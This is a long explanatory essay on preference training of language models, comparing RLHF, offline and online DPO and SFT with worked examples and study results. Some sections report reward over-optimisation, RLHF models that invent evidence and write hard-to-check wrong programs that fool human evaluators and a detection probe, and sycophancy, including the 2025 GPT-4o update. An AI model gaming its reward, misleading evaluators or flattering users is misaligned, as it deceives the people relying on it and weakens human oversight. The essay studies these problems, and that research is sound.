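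Staying close to the original model is useful if training might disturb its other abilities. It has no value in itself, though, and a developer who wants full sentences would prefer the SFT model. The example also assumes that the model already answers correctly some of the time. If it never does, RLHF has no correct answers to make more frequent, and a demonstration would introduce the answer more quickly.

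### What a fixed set of comparisons leaves open

Offline DPO has a weakness of its own, because its dataset may contain no examples of what the trained policy goes on to write. Suppose a reference model has three endings for the bear story, and the dataset contains many comparisons between A and B but none involving C. The DPO loss depends only on how much A has gained on B relative to the reference model. These two policies have exactly the same loss:

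| | Ending A | Ending B | Ending C | KL distance from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0 |
| First policy | 72.7% | 7.3% | 20% | 0.31 |
| Second policy | 10% | 1% | 89% | 1.15 |

The second policy nearly always writes an ending that nobody has judged. DPO can drift toward such a policy because its loss can fall while both of the compared answers become less probable, which shifts probability to other answers. RLHF has some protection because it calculates the KL penalty on the policy's own answers. A policy that mostly wrote ending C would incur a larger penalty, and training would push it back unless the reward model scored C very highly. But the reward model wasn't trained on ending C either, so its score could be badly wrong.

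Song, Swamy and colleagues proved a general version of this in *The importance of online data* (2024). For an offline method to control the KL distance, the comparisons have to cover every answer the policy could produce, while a method that samples from the policy can work with less coverage. Swamy and colleagues discuss two other explanations from the same year. Tajwar and colleagues argued that online methods, which train on the model's new answers, are better at reaching a high reward when the best-scoring answers lie outside the dataset. Tang and colleagues tested several explanations, rejected them, and concluded that a model's own samples are valuable in themselves.

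### Why the two routes should tie

An advantage for RLHF over DPO is surprisingly hard to explain. The reward model learns from the same comparisons that DPO uses. The policy writes the fresh answers and the reward model scores them, so people add no new information. If anything, the reward model may have lost some of what the comparisons contained. Processing data can't increase what it reveals about its source, a result in information theory known as the data processing inequality.

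Swamy and colleagues turned this puzzle into a theorem. In DPO, the policy's scaled log-ratio serves as an answer's score. Assume that an ordinary reward model can express exactly the same scores as the policy can, and that training always finds the best solution. The argument then goes:

1. Fit a reward model $\hat r$ to the comparisons as closely as possible.
2. Find the policy that maximises $\hat r$ minus the KL penalty. By the reweighting formula, its scaled log-ratio is $\hat r$ plus a constant for each prompt.
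3. The constant cancels in every comparison, so this policy fits the comparisons exactly as well as $\hat r$ does.
4. No policy can fit them better, because policies and reward models can express the same scores. The RLHF policy is therefore also a best solution for DPO.

The theorem holds for any dataset, however small or unbalanced. It shows that DPO and RLHF share a set of solutions, but it doesn't guarantee that they will reach the same one. This is consistent with the example of the three endings, where both policies are best solutions for DPO, and RLHF would also produce the second if its reward model scored ending C highly enough.

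### What happened on Reddit summaries

The team tested whether the two routes perform equally well on Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit data, using open language models from the Pythia family. They trained a model with SFT on 117,000 posts with summaries, then with offline DPO on about 93,000 human comparisons. For the online route, they used the same comparisons to train a reward model, starting from the same SFT model. The SFT model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. DPO on these pairs used the same loss, settings and number of training steps as offline DPO, so only the training pairs differed.

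GPT-4o then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones for 600 posts. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates, averaged over three training runs:

| | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
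| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

With the same amount of training from the same SFT model, online DPO had a higher win rate than offline DPO, by 6.4 points for the smaller model and 5.9 for the larger. Giving the smaller offline DPO model a round of online DPO also led to a win rate 7.1 points higher than giving it a second pass over the human comparisons. The first version of the paper reported a larger advantage of 10 to 12 points in an experiment that varied the number of comparisons, but the later version omits that experiment. With 600 posts, each win rate has a sampling error of about two points, so the six-point differences are probably real, but differences of one or two points may not be.

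The team also evaluated policies without GPT-4o, using a measure that combines fit to the human comparisons with closeness to the reference model. Online DPO improved the offline DPO model on this measure too, so the gains didn't come only from exploiting GPT-4o's preferences.

This experiment compares two kinds of preference training, so its explanation applies to SFT only by analogy. But the SFT row can be used to roughly separate the effect of judgements from the effect of training on the model's own text. Moving from SFT to offline DPO added about 24 points for each model while the text stayed fixed, and switching to the model's own text added about 6 more. On these figures, judgements account for roughly four-fifths of the gain.

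That probably overstates the effect of judging. The comparisons contain summaries from a variety of models, so offline DPO differed from SFT in its training text as well as its training signal. Fine-tuning the SFT model on the preferred summaries alone would separate the two effects by showing how much of the 24 points came from the text. The "online" training was also only weakly on-policy, because the model wrote all its summaries before training began. Full RLHF, in which the model writes new summaries as it improves, might have gained more.

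### Testing the explanations

Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap before proposing their own. They repeat the information argument against Tang and colleagues' view that the model's own samples are valuable in themselves. The labels on those samples, they point out, come from a reward model that has seen only the old data. Given that reward model, one could in principle calculate the best policy without sampling any answers. But nobody can do that calculation over every possible summary, so sampling may still be the only practical way to find the policy.

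On coverage, they point out that adding a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO narrows the gap without closing it, and that some offline methods with no explicit tie to a reference model also work well. They add that their own offline and online runs used the same form of regularisation. This last point is weak because, under the coverage argument, the same formula controls the policy better when the pairs come from the policy itself, as the online pairs did.

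Fresh samples might also make training easier without adding information, much as extra numbers make a sudoku easier to solve even when the original ones already determine the solution. If so, more samples should help more. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO raised the win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger. This is evidence against a steady benefit from extra samples, though the first batch may already have provided the full benefit.

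A reward model might instead learn better than a policy from varied data. In a maze, a reward model can learn from a few successful routes that reaching the exit without walking through walls is better than anything else, while a policy has to learn which way to turn in every cell. To test this, the team replaced the human comparisons with a much narrower dataset, in which the SFT model wrote both summaries and GPT-4o picked the better one. If varied data explained the gap, this change should have shrunk it.

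| 1.4 billion parameters | Human comparisons of varied summaries | GPT-4o comparisons of the SFT model's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 56.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3% | 65.2% |

Online DPO still improved the offline DPO model by 8.4 points, which Swamy and colleagues take as evidence against the varied-data explanation. But the first two rows show that the online advantage shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0 when both methods started from the SFT model. The team finds this unsurprising, because both methods were then training on the same model's summaries and differed only in whether GPT-4o or the reward model labelled them. It is also what we would expect if the source of the text matters. However, the labels changed along with the text, and GPT-4o both labelled the offline data and judged the final results,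 which should favour offline DPO. The experiment therefore doesn't settle how much of the original gap came from the text.

The remaining explanation is that reward models generalise better than policies do. The team trained the same network to predict human choices in three ways. On held-out comparisons, where guessing would score 0.5, the smaller models reached likelihoods of 0.593 as an ordinary reward model with a single output, 0.567 using the sum of token log-probabilities, and 0.526 using DPO's log-ratio. The ordinary reward model was also the best at choosing from up to 25 new summaries. These results support the explanation but leave open why the same network, trained on the same comparisons, predicts them better when it outputs a single score than when the prediction is calculated from its token probabilities.

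### A simple judge and a complicated writer

Swamy and colleagues argue that the rule for judging a summary is simpler than the rule for writing one. Neural networks tend to need less data to learn simple functions, even when the network is large enough to represent complicated ones. Training a reward model on a limited number of comparisons therefore produces a fairly simple judging rule that fits them. Reinforcement learning then considers only policies that are optimal under some simple judging rule, while DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but don't correspond to any simple idea of quality.

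The bear story shows why writing can be more complicated even when the two tasks are mathematically equivalent. Suppose a story earns one point if the bear gets home and nothing otherwise. A reward model only has to check the ending. A policy has to choose the first word long before the ending exists, so it needs to know where each opening tends to lead. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, describe what it has to learn with a value $q$ for each next token. Written in one step, it is

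$$q(y_t) \;=\; \beta \log \mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\Big],$$

where the average runs over all the ways the reference model might finish the story after token $y_t$. If the bear gets home in 90% of the reference model's stories that begin with "Once" and 30% of those that begin with "Bruno", then at $\beta=0.1$ the ideal policy triples the odds of "Once" against "Bruno". The reward has nothing to do with opening words, but the policy needs an adjustment like this for every token in every possible context, and the right size depends on the reference model's habits.

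Shi and colleagues prove that DPO can need more data than training a separate reward model. In an artificial task with two-token answers, they describe each answer by $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect the reward of the first token. After $n$ comparisons, the error of the best reward model shrinks like $k\log d/n$, while DPO's can't shrink faster than $d/n$. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, and ignoring constants, DPO needs about 14 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy. DPO can't take advantage of the reward depending on so few features, because combining the reward with the reference model's probabilities makes nearly all of them relevant.

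The advantage is less secure than the proof suggests. The efficient reward learner has to search over combinations of features, which quickly becomes impractical. The team gives a guarantee for a practical method too, but the lower limit for DPO holds only with at least roughly $d^2$ comparisons, and by then the practical method's guarantee is no better than DPO's. They did find the same pattern in a small experiment, though. When they trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons about safety and quality, ordinary reward models did better than DPO's implicit ones as the data became scarcer.

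Swamy and colleagues looked for evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters picked the best summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter writing model almost as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model did. Using a larger reward model didn't help a small writing model either. The larger writing model did produce better summaries, so size mattered much more for writing than for judging.

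### Tasks where the gain disappears

If the gain arises because judging is simpler than writing, it should disappear on tasks where judging isn't simpler. The team tried to remove this difference in complexity in two ways.

They first made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries. A writer who plans only a couple of words ahead doesn't need to know much more than a judge. GPT-4o produced and ranked the training pairs, and judged the results on 6,000 posts. Offline DPO raised the smaller model's win rate from 6.3% to 21.9%, and a round of online DPO raised it only to 23.2%. That is a gain of 1.3 points, compared with 9.6 points for full-length summaries.

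They then made judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. The models never saw the reference summary for a new post. A perfect judge would have to know that summary word for word, and anyone who knew it could write it down. Online DPO didn't improve ROUGE-L, which went from 0.354 to 0.352. A second pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, to 0.358, so the offline model still had room to improve.

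Both results fit the prediction, but other explanations fit them too. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them, and the coverage argument also predicts a smaller gain. On ROUGE-L, the reward model had to predict how closely a summary would match a text that wasn't in its input. Online training with an inaccurate reward model shouldn't help much under any of the explanations. Two-word summaries also have lower win rates overall, so their gain isn't directly comparable to the gain for full-length summaries.

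The simple-judge explanation covers more of the results than its rivals, including why the ordinary reward model predicts human choices better than DPO. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found the least evidence against it, and they don't rule out that the other factors contribute. They also haven't tested the explanation's prediction that online training should help most on long tasks that require planning, such as conversations with many turns or work by AI agents, because writing is most complicated compared with judging in those tasks.

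### When a reward model makes things worse

A separate reward model can also do harm if it is too limited to capture what people want. Shi and colleagues worked out which method is better with unlimited comparisons, where the only problem is what each model can represent.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the ideal policy | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
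| Policy can't | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better | Either can win |

Suppose readers prefer funny stories, but the reward model can't distinguish funny stories from unfunny ones. RLHF will then optimise the policy for whatever the reward model did learn, even if the policy can write funny stories. DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, so it can still recover the ideal policy.

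When the policy is the limited one, RLHF finds the best policy within those limits, as measured by the true reward. DPO finds the one that best fits the comparisons, which isn't always the one that writes the best answers. In the bottom-right case, the two methods tie again if the reward model and the policy have exactly the same limitations.

Shi and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 Large, with an existing harmlessness-scoring model as the true reward. They weakened the reward model by training only its last block of layers and its output, and weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks. RLHF did better when the policy was weakened, and a version of online DPO did better when the reward model was weakened. Online DPO also did better when both were weakened, which they attribute to the reward model being the weaker of the two in their setup.

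Shi and colleagues suggest that the same distinction explains some conflicting results in earlier work. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO could beat RLHF, but with a reward model that started from GPT-2 Large and that Shi and colleagues considered relatively weak. Other teams found that RLHF did better when the reward model was good or the reward signal was perfect. This is an after-the-fact interpretation, and the experiments differed in many other ways.

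Shi and colleagues' online DPO also differs from the version in Swamy and colleagues' Reddit experiment. In Shi and colleagues' theory, the labels on new pairs follow the judges' true preferences, whereas the labels in the Reddit experiment came from a reward model trained on the old comparisons. New judgements add information, so there is no puzzle about where an online advantage could come from. With these judgements, online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO when the reward model and the policy share the same limitations, because the new comparisons cover the answers the policy is now writing. The InstructGPT and backflipping robot teams similarly collected new comparisons as their policies improved.

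## What happens when the judge is wrong

Preference training makes high-scoring answers more common, whether they are good or just overrated by the judge. A search for high scores will find both kinds, much as the Q\*bert policy found a trick that earned points without good play. A model can therefore score far higher than its demonstrators while giving worse answers than they did.

The reweighting example from earlier shows that even a rare scoring error can do harm. The demonstrators' answers had quality 4, 3, 2 or 1 and averaged 2.02. Suppose the SFT model also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing a worthless answer (quality 0) that the reward model scores at 6. Every other score is correct.

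| | Chance of the worthless answer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.01% | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| $\beta=1$ | 0.4% | 2.56 | 2.53 |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 8.9% | 3.40 | 2.86 |
| $\beta=0.25$ | 92.7% | 5.84 | 0.28 |

At first, training improves the answers despite the reward model's mistake. Then quality collapses while the average score keeps rising, so the problem can't be detected from that score.

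### The shape of over-optimisation

Tracing this curve with human judges would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team used 90% of the pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimised a language model against each proxy. They then scored the optimised models' answers with the gold model to see how true quality had changed.

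They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers and leaves the model's parameters alone. Best-of-n has a KL cost too, because the chosen answers follow a different distribution from the model's ordinary ones. If an answer scores higher than a share $u$ of the model's answers, choosing the best of $n$ multiplies its probability by $nu^{n-1}$. With $n=16$, the very best answer becomes 16 times as likely and a middling one about 2,000 times less likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers gives

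$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n=16$ this is $2.773 - 0.938$, or about 1.84. The cost grows slowly, reaching 5.9 at $n=1{,}000$ and 10 at $n=60{,}000$.

Write $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ for the distance from the starting policy, and count gold reward from that policy's average. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted their results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

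Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty. Under the first formula, quality peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The table uses invented coefficients, with $\alpha=1$ throughout.

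| Answers sampled | KL | Gold reward, $\beta=0.25$ | Gold reward, $\beta=0.125$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 | 1.91 |

The team settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and reached higher peaks. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly depended on the reward model's size, so the benefit of a larger one came almost entirely from weaker over-optimisation.

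Training the reward model on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one, but using four times as many comparisons helped a lot. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and had less to gain, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL distance.

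KL is a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning reached a given score at a much higher KL, partly because a policy can change in ways that don't affect the reward.

### Noise and unfamiliar answers

A reward model can be wrong in at least two ways. Its scores may contain random noise, so that some of the highest scores are lucky. If true quality has variance $V_q$ and the noise is independent with variance $V_z$, and both follow bell curves, an answer's expected advantage in quality is its advantage in score times

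$$\frac{V_q}{V_q+V_z}.$$

If the judge's random errors have the same variance as the answers' true quality, an answer that scores two points above average is expected to be one point above average in quality. Such noise makes progress slower than the scores suggest, but a higher score still means higher expected quality.

Something else must therefore cause the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if the longer answer was better in every comparison the reward model was trained on, it may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length stops helping.

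The 2022 experiment left the role of data less clear than that of model size, because the coefficients didn't change smoothly with the number of comparisons. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a single law that covers both the number of comparisons and the KL budget. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the law explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. It holds across model sizes and noise levels, and for both best-of-n and direct reweighting of the policy. Over-optimisation is therefore not peculiar to GPT-3, but both papers use another reward model as the gold standard, so neither experiment can show what happens when the human judges are wrong.

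### Three attempts to delay the fall

The KL penalty is the standard protection, but Gao and colleagues found that it helped surprisingly little. At a given KL distance, a policy trained with the penalty had a higher proxy score than one trained without it, but no higher gold score. The penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

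Fresh comparisons should help more, because they train the reward model on the answers the policy has started to write. If training covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the fitted curve implies an extra gold reward of $\beta d\ln k$. Four rounds would add about $1.4\beta d$. This result is derived rather than measured. It assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. Christiano and colleagues' training failed on Pong when they collected comparisons only at the start, which is consistent with fresh comparisons helping.

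Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust scores on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested two cautious rules: using the lowest score from any model, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average score. Best-of-n sampling showed no over-optimisation with either rule, but it did with a plain average when 25% of the labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty, so the KL penalty may be more useful combined with these rules than alone.

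Running several reward models takes a lot of computing resources. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead put three scoring outputs on one shared network and got gold scores similar to those from three separate networks. However, an ensemble can only detect mistakes that its members don't share. If the judges who made the comparisons were all fooled by the same thing, every member will learn the same mistake.

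### When people approve of wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training can lead a model to fool people as well as reward models. The researchers applied ordinary RLHF to 7-billion-parameter models that had already been through SFT, then asked people to judge answers from before and after RLHF.

In the first task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In the second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

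For the questions, the team used two reward models, one specific and one general. The specific model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the general one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the simple checks that evaluators had used in a pilot study.

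| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in true accuracy | little or none | little or none | little or none |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

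With the specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. In programming, approvals and errors rose by almost the same amount. If the programs were correct as often as before, nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs.

The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed all of the evaluators' own tests, which the models had never seen. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540), so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

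Three minutes is very short for a passage that takes about 15 minutes to read, so people with more time would probably do better. But the reward model with the largest effect on error rates was trained on judgments from people with no time limit, so giving judges unlimited time during training didn't prevent the problem.

Detecting the misleading answers automatically also failed. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, had found flawed programs almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF model. Helping the judges looks more promising. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, labellers who saw a model's criticisms found more of the planted flaws, though still fewer than half.

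### Agreeing with the user

People also tend to like answers that agree with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or endorse their views at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs.

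Those features alone predicted people's choices on new pairs 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. The data also favoured truthful answers, so when the user was mistaken, it favoured both agreeing with them and telling the truth.

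To see whether truth or agreement with the user counted for more, the team wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions. The reward model for Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic assistant, rated a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually rated a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still rated the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. These sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive, since a reward model had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers also preferred the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

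Later evidence suggests that the pressure towards flattery is confined to certain kinds of prompt. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating than the rejected ones on average, with many ties. The largest differences were often on prompts where agreement was appropriate.

Even a small reward advantage for agreeing can have a large effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that light optimisation increases agreement with false beliefs when agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 0.2 points more than a correction, and the model starts out agreeing 30% of the time. With a KL weight of $\beta=0.1$, the reweighting formula multiplies the odds of agreeing by 7.4, and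 the rate rises to 76%. A model that starts at 1% reaches only 7%, so the result depends heavily on how sycophantic the model is before preference training.

Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop the rate from rising, which in this example would be 0.2 points. In practice, it is hard to apply the penalty only where the user is mistaken. Sharma and colleagues tried something simpler, adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation that the reward model scored. On the misconception prompts, best-of-n sampling with this reward model gave somewhat less sycophantic answers than with the original. When the original reward model chose from 4,096 answers to each of the hardest prompts, about 75% of its choices were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge of truth.

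In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) lists several changes in the update that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

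The checks before release had the same weakness as the reward. A small group of users tried the update and liked it, as one would expect of a model trained partly on users' approval. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update on the strength of the favourable numbers. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the user trials look good.

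### Longer and more alike

A reward model can easily overvalue length. Suppose it adds 0.002 points per word. A bear story with 500 extra words gains one point, which multiplies its odds by about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. Gao and colleagues saw policies in the InstructGPT setting produce very long answers where short ones would have been better. Wen and colleagues also cite *A Long Way to Go* (2023), in which a model trained on a reward learned from Stack Exchange upvotes wrote longer answers of lower quality. Stiennon and colleagues removed very long and very short summaries from their dataset, which addresses one source of this bias but doesn't limit what the policy writes later.

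Preference training can also reduce variety without any judge making a mistake. Suppose 60% of readers prefer a funny ending to the bear story and 40% a sad one. The Bradley-Terry model turns this into a score difference of 0.41. With $\beta=0.1$, a model that started out writing each ending half the time would end up writing the funny one 98% of the time. Readers who prefer the sad ending would rarely get one, even though the reward model describes the readers' preferences accurately.

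Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that RLHF reduced variety among answers to the same prompt and across different prompts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* tracked the loss of variety through each stage of Olmo 3's training, measuring variety as the average difference in meaning between 16 answers to the same prompt. The figures are percentages of the base model's variety. The reasoning and chat models were trained on different data.

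| | Change in SFT | Change in DPO | Change in reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Chat model | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93 |

SFT caused most of the loss of diversity in both full pipelines. The reasoning model lost more at that stage, perhaps because its demonstrations came from just two other models. For stories, the number of effectively different answers among the 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, although a language-model judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

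Some of the loss of variety is welcome, because wrong answers add variety too. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a set of short programming exercises and 83% on instructions with explicit constraints. When the reasoning model answered without its written reasoning, accuracy fell on the harder tasks and variety didn't recover.

### Faults that copying passes on

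SFT has no reward model to exploit, so it can't over-optimise in Gao and colleagues' sense. A model trained this way can still be sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 already was before reinforcement learning began. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training for three open models, SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. These are the averages across the three:

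| | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when challenged | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Flatters or spares the user when giving advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. SFT made the models better at defending correct answers, but much more inclined to echo opinions and validate people who asked for advice. Yang and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy. In each model, the four datasets that activated it most were all SFT datasets.

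This is good evidence that removing preference training wouldn't remove sycophancy. It is weaker evidence about the effect of human approval, because most of the preference labels for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 came from language-model judges or rankings by model size, not from people. The results are therefore compatible with OpenAI's account, in which users' ratings were part of the reward.

The table also doesn't show that copying people makes a model sycophantic. Many of the demonstrations for Olmo 3's chat model came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had already trained on preferences. SFT on their answers could pass on habits they learned from OpenAI's reward models. To separate this effect from that of copying people, researchers would have to fine-tune the same base models on demonstrations written only by people and repeat the tests.

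## Experiments that compare preference-trained models with their demonstrators

The most direct test is to show a judge two answers to the same prompt, one from the model and one from a demonstrator. OpenAI ran this test in 2020 with summaries of Reddit posts and in 2021 with answers to general questions. Both models are obsolete, but the experiments are still useful because people wrote the demonstrations. Other language models wrote many of the demonstrations for Olmo 3, so comparing it with its demonstrators would mostly mean comparing it with other models.

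### Reddit summaries

The demonstrators in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment were Reddit users who had added a short summary to their own posts. Contractors judged the models by choosing between the poster's summary and a model's. Contractors from the same pool had also made the comparisons that trained the reward model.

| Model | How often judges chose it over the poster |
|---|---|
| SFT, about 13 billion parameters | 43% |
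| RLHF, 1.3 billion parameters | 61% |
| RLHF, 6.7 billion parameters | about 70% |

Both RLHF models beat the average demonstrator, and the smaller one also beat an SFT model ten times its size. These results are evidence that preference-trained models can exceed their demonstrators in two of the three senses.

Some of the advantage came from length. The RLHF models had learned to write longer summaries within the 48-token limit, and longer summaries can cover more. To adjust for this, the team fitted a formula to the judges' choices:

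$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(a_A - a_B + c\,\log\frac{\text{length of } A}{\text{length of } B}\Big).$$

Each source of summaries has its own quality score $a$, and $c$ measures how much the judges favour length. Setting the length term to zero gives the expected win rate for summaries of equal length, which was about 65% for the larger RLHF model. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over the SFT model of the same size.

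The contractors also rated summaries individually on a seven-point scale. They gave a perfect score to 45% of the larger RLHF model's summaries, 23% of the posters' summaries and 20% of those from the SFT model of the same size. The RLHF models improved most on coverage, meaning how much of the post's important information the summary included.

The comparison was a little unfair to the posters, because OpenAI asked the judges how well each summary would inform someone who couldn't see the post, while a poster's readers have the whole post in front of them. In one example, a man is nervous about a first date at the beach. In his own summary, he says he is terrified and asks what to bring and do. The RLHF model's summary adds that the date is tomorrow and that the couple will cycle there. These details make the summary more informative, but the man had no reason to repeat them to people who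 had just read his post.

The experiment can't show whether the model beats the best demonstrator, because each post has only one human summary. The Bradley-Terry model gives a rough idea if we extend it to rankings, so that each answer's chance of coming first is proportional to $e^{r}$. A model that beats a typical poster 70% of the time has a weight of 7/3 to the poster's 1. If five equally skilled people summarised the same post, the model would come first with probability

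$$\frac{7/3}{7/3+5} \approx 32\%.$$

The model's answer has about a 6% chance of beating the best of forty people's answers, so a model can be clearly better than the average demonstrator and still nearly always lose to the best one.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested their Reddit models on news articles. The benefit of preference training carried over, but the larger RLHF model still scored below the human reference summaries. It averaged 5.25 out of 7, compared with 4.41 for the SFT model of the same size and 5.54 for the references. Its summaries were just over half as long as the references, so they might have scored higher if they had been longer.

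The study lacks an important baseline, an SFT model trained on careful summaries written to the judges' own standard. Such a model might have closed much of the gap. The contractors spent thousands of hours on comparisons, and the team couldn't afford to have them spend as long writing summaries.

### Answers from a browsing model

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave their demonstrators and judges very similar instructions, so the demonstrators knew what the judges would look for. The demonstrators were contractors who researched questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" in a text-based web browser, collected quotations and wrote answers with references. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 of these demonstrations, including the browsing, and trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons. Their best system wrote 64 answers to each question and returned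 the one that the reward model scored highest.

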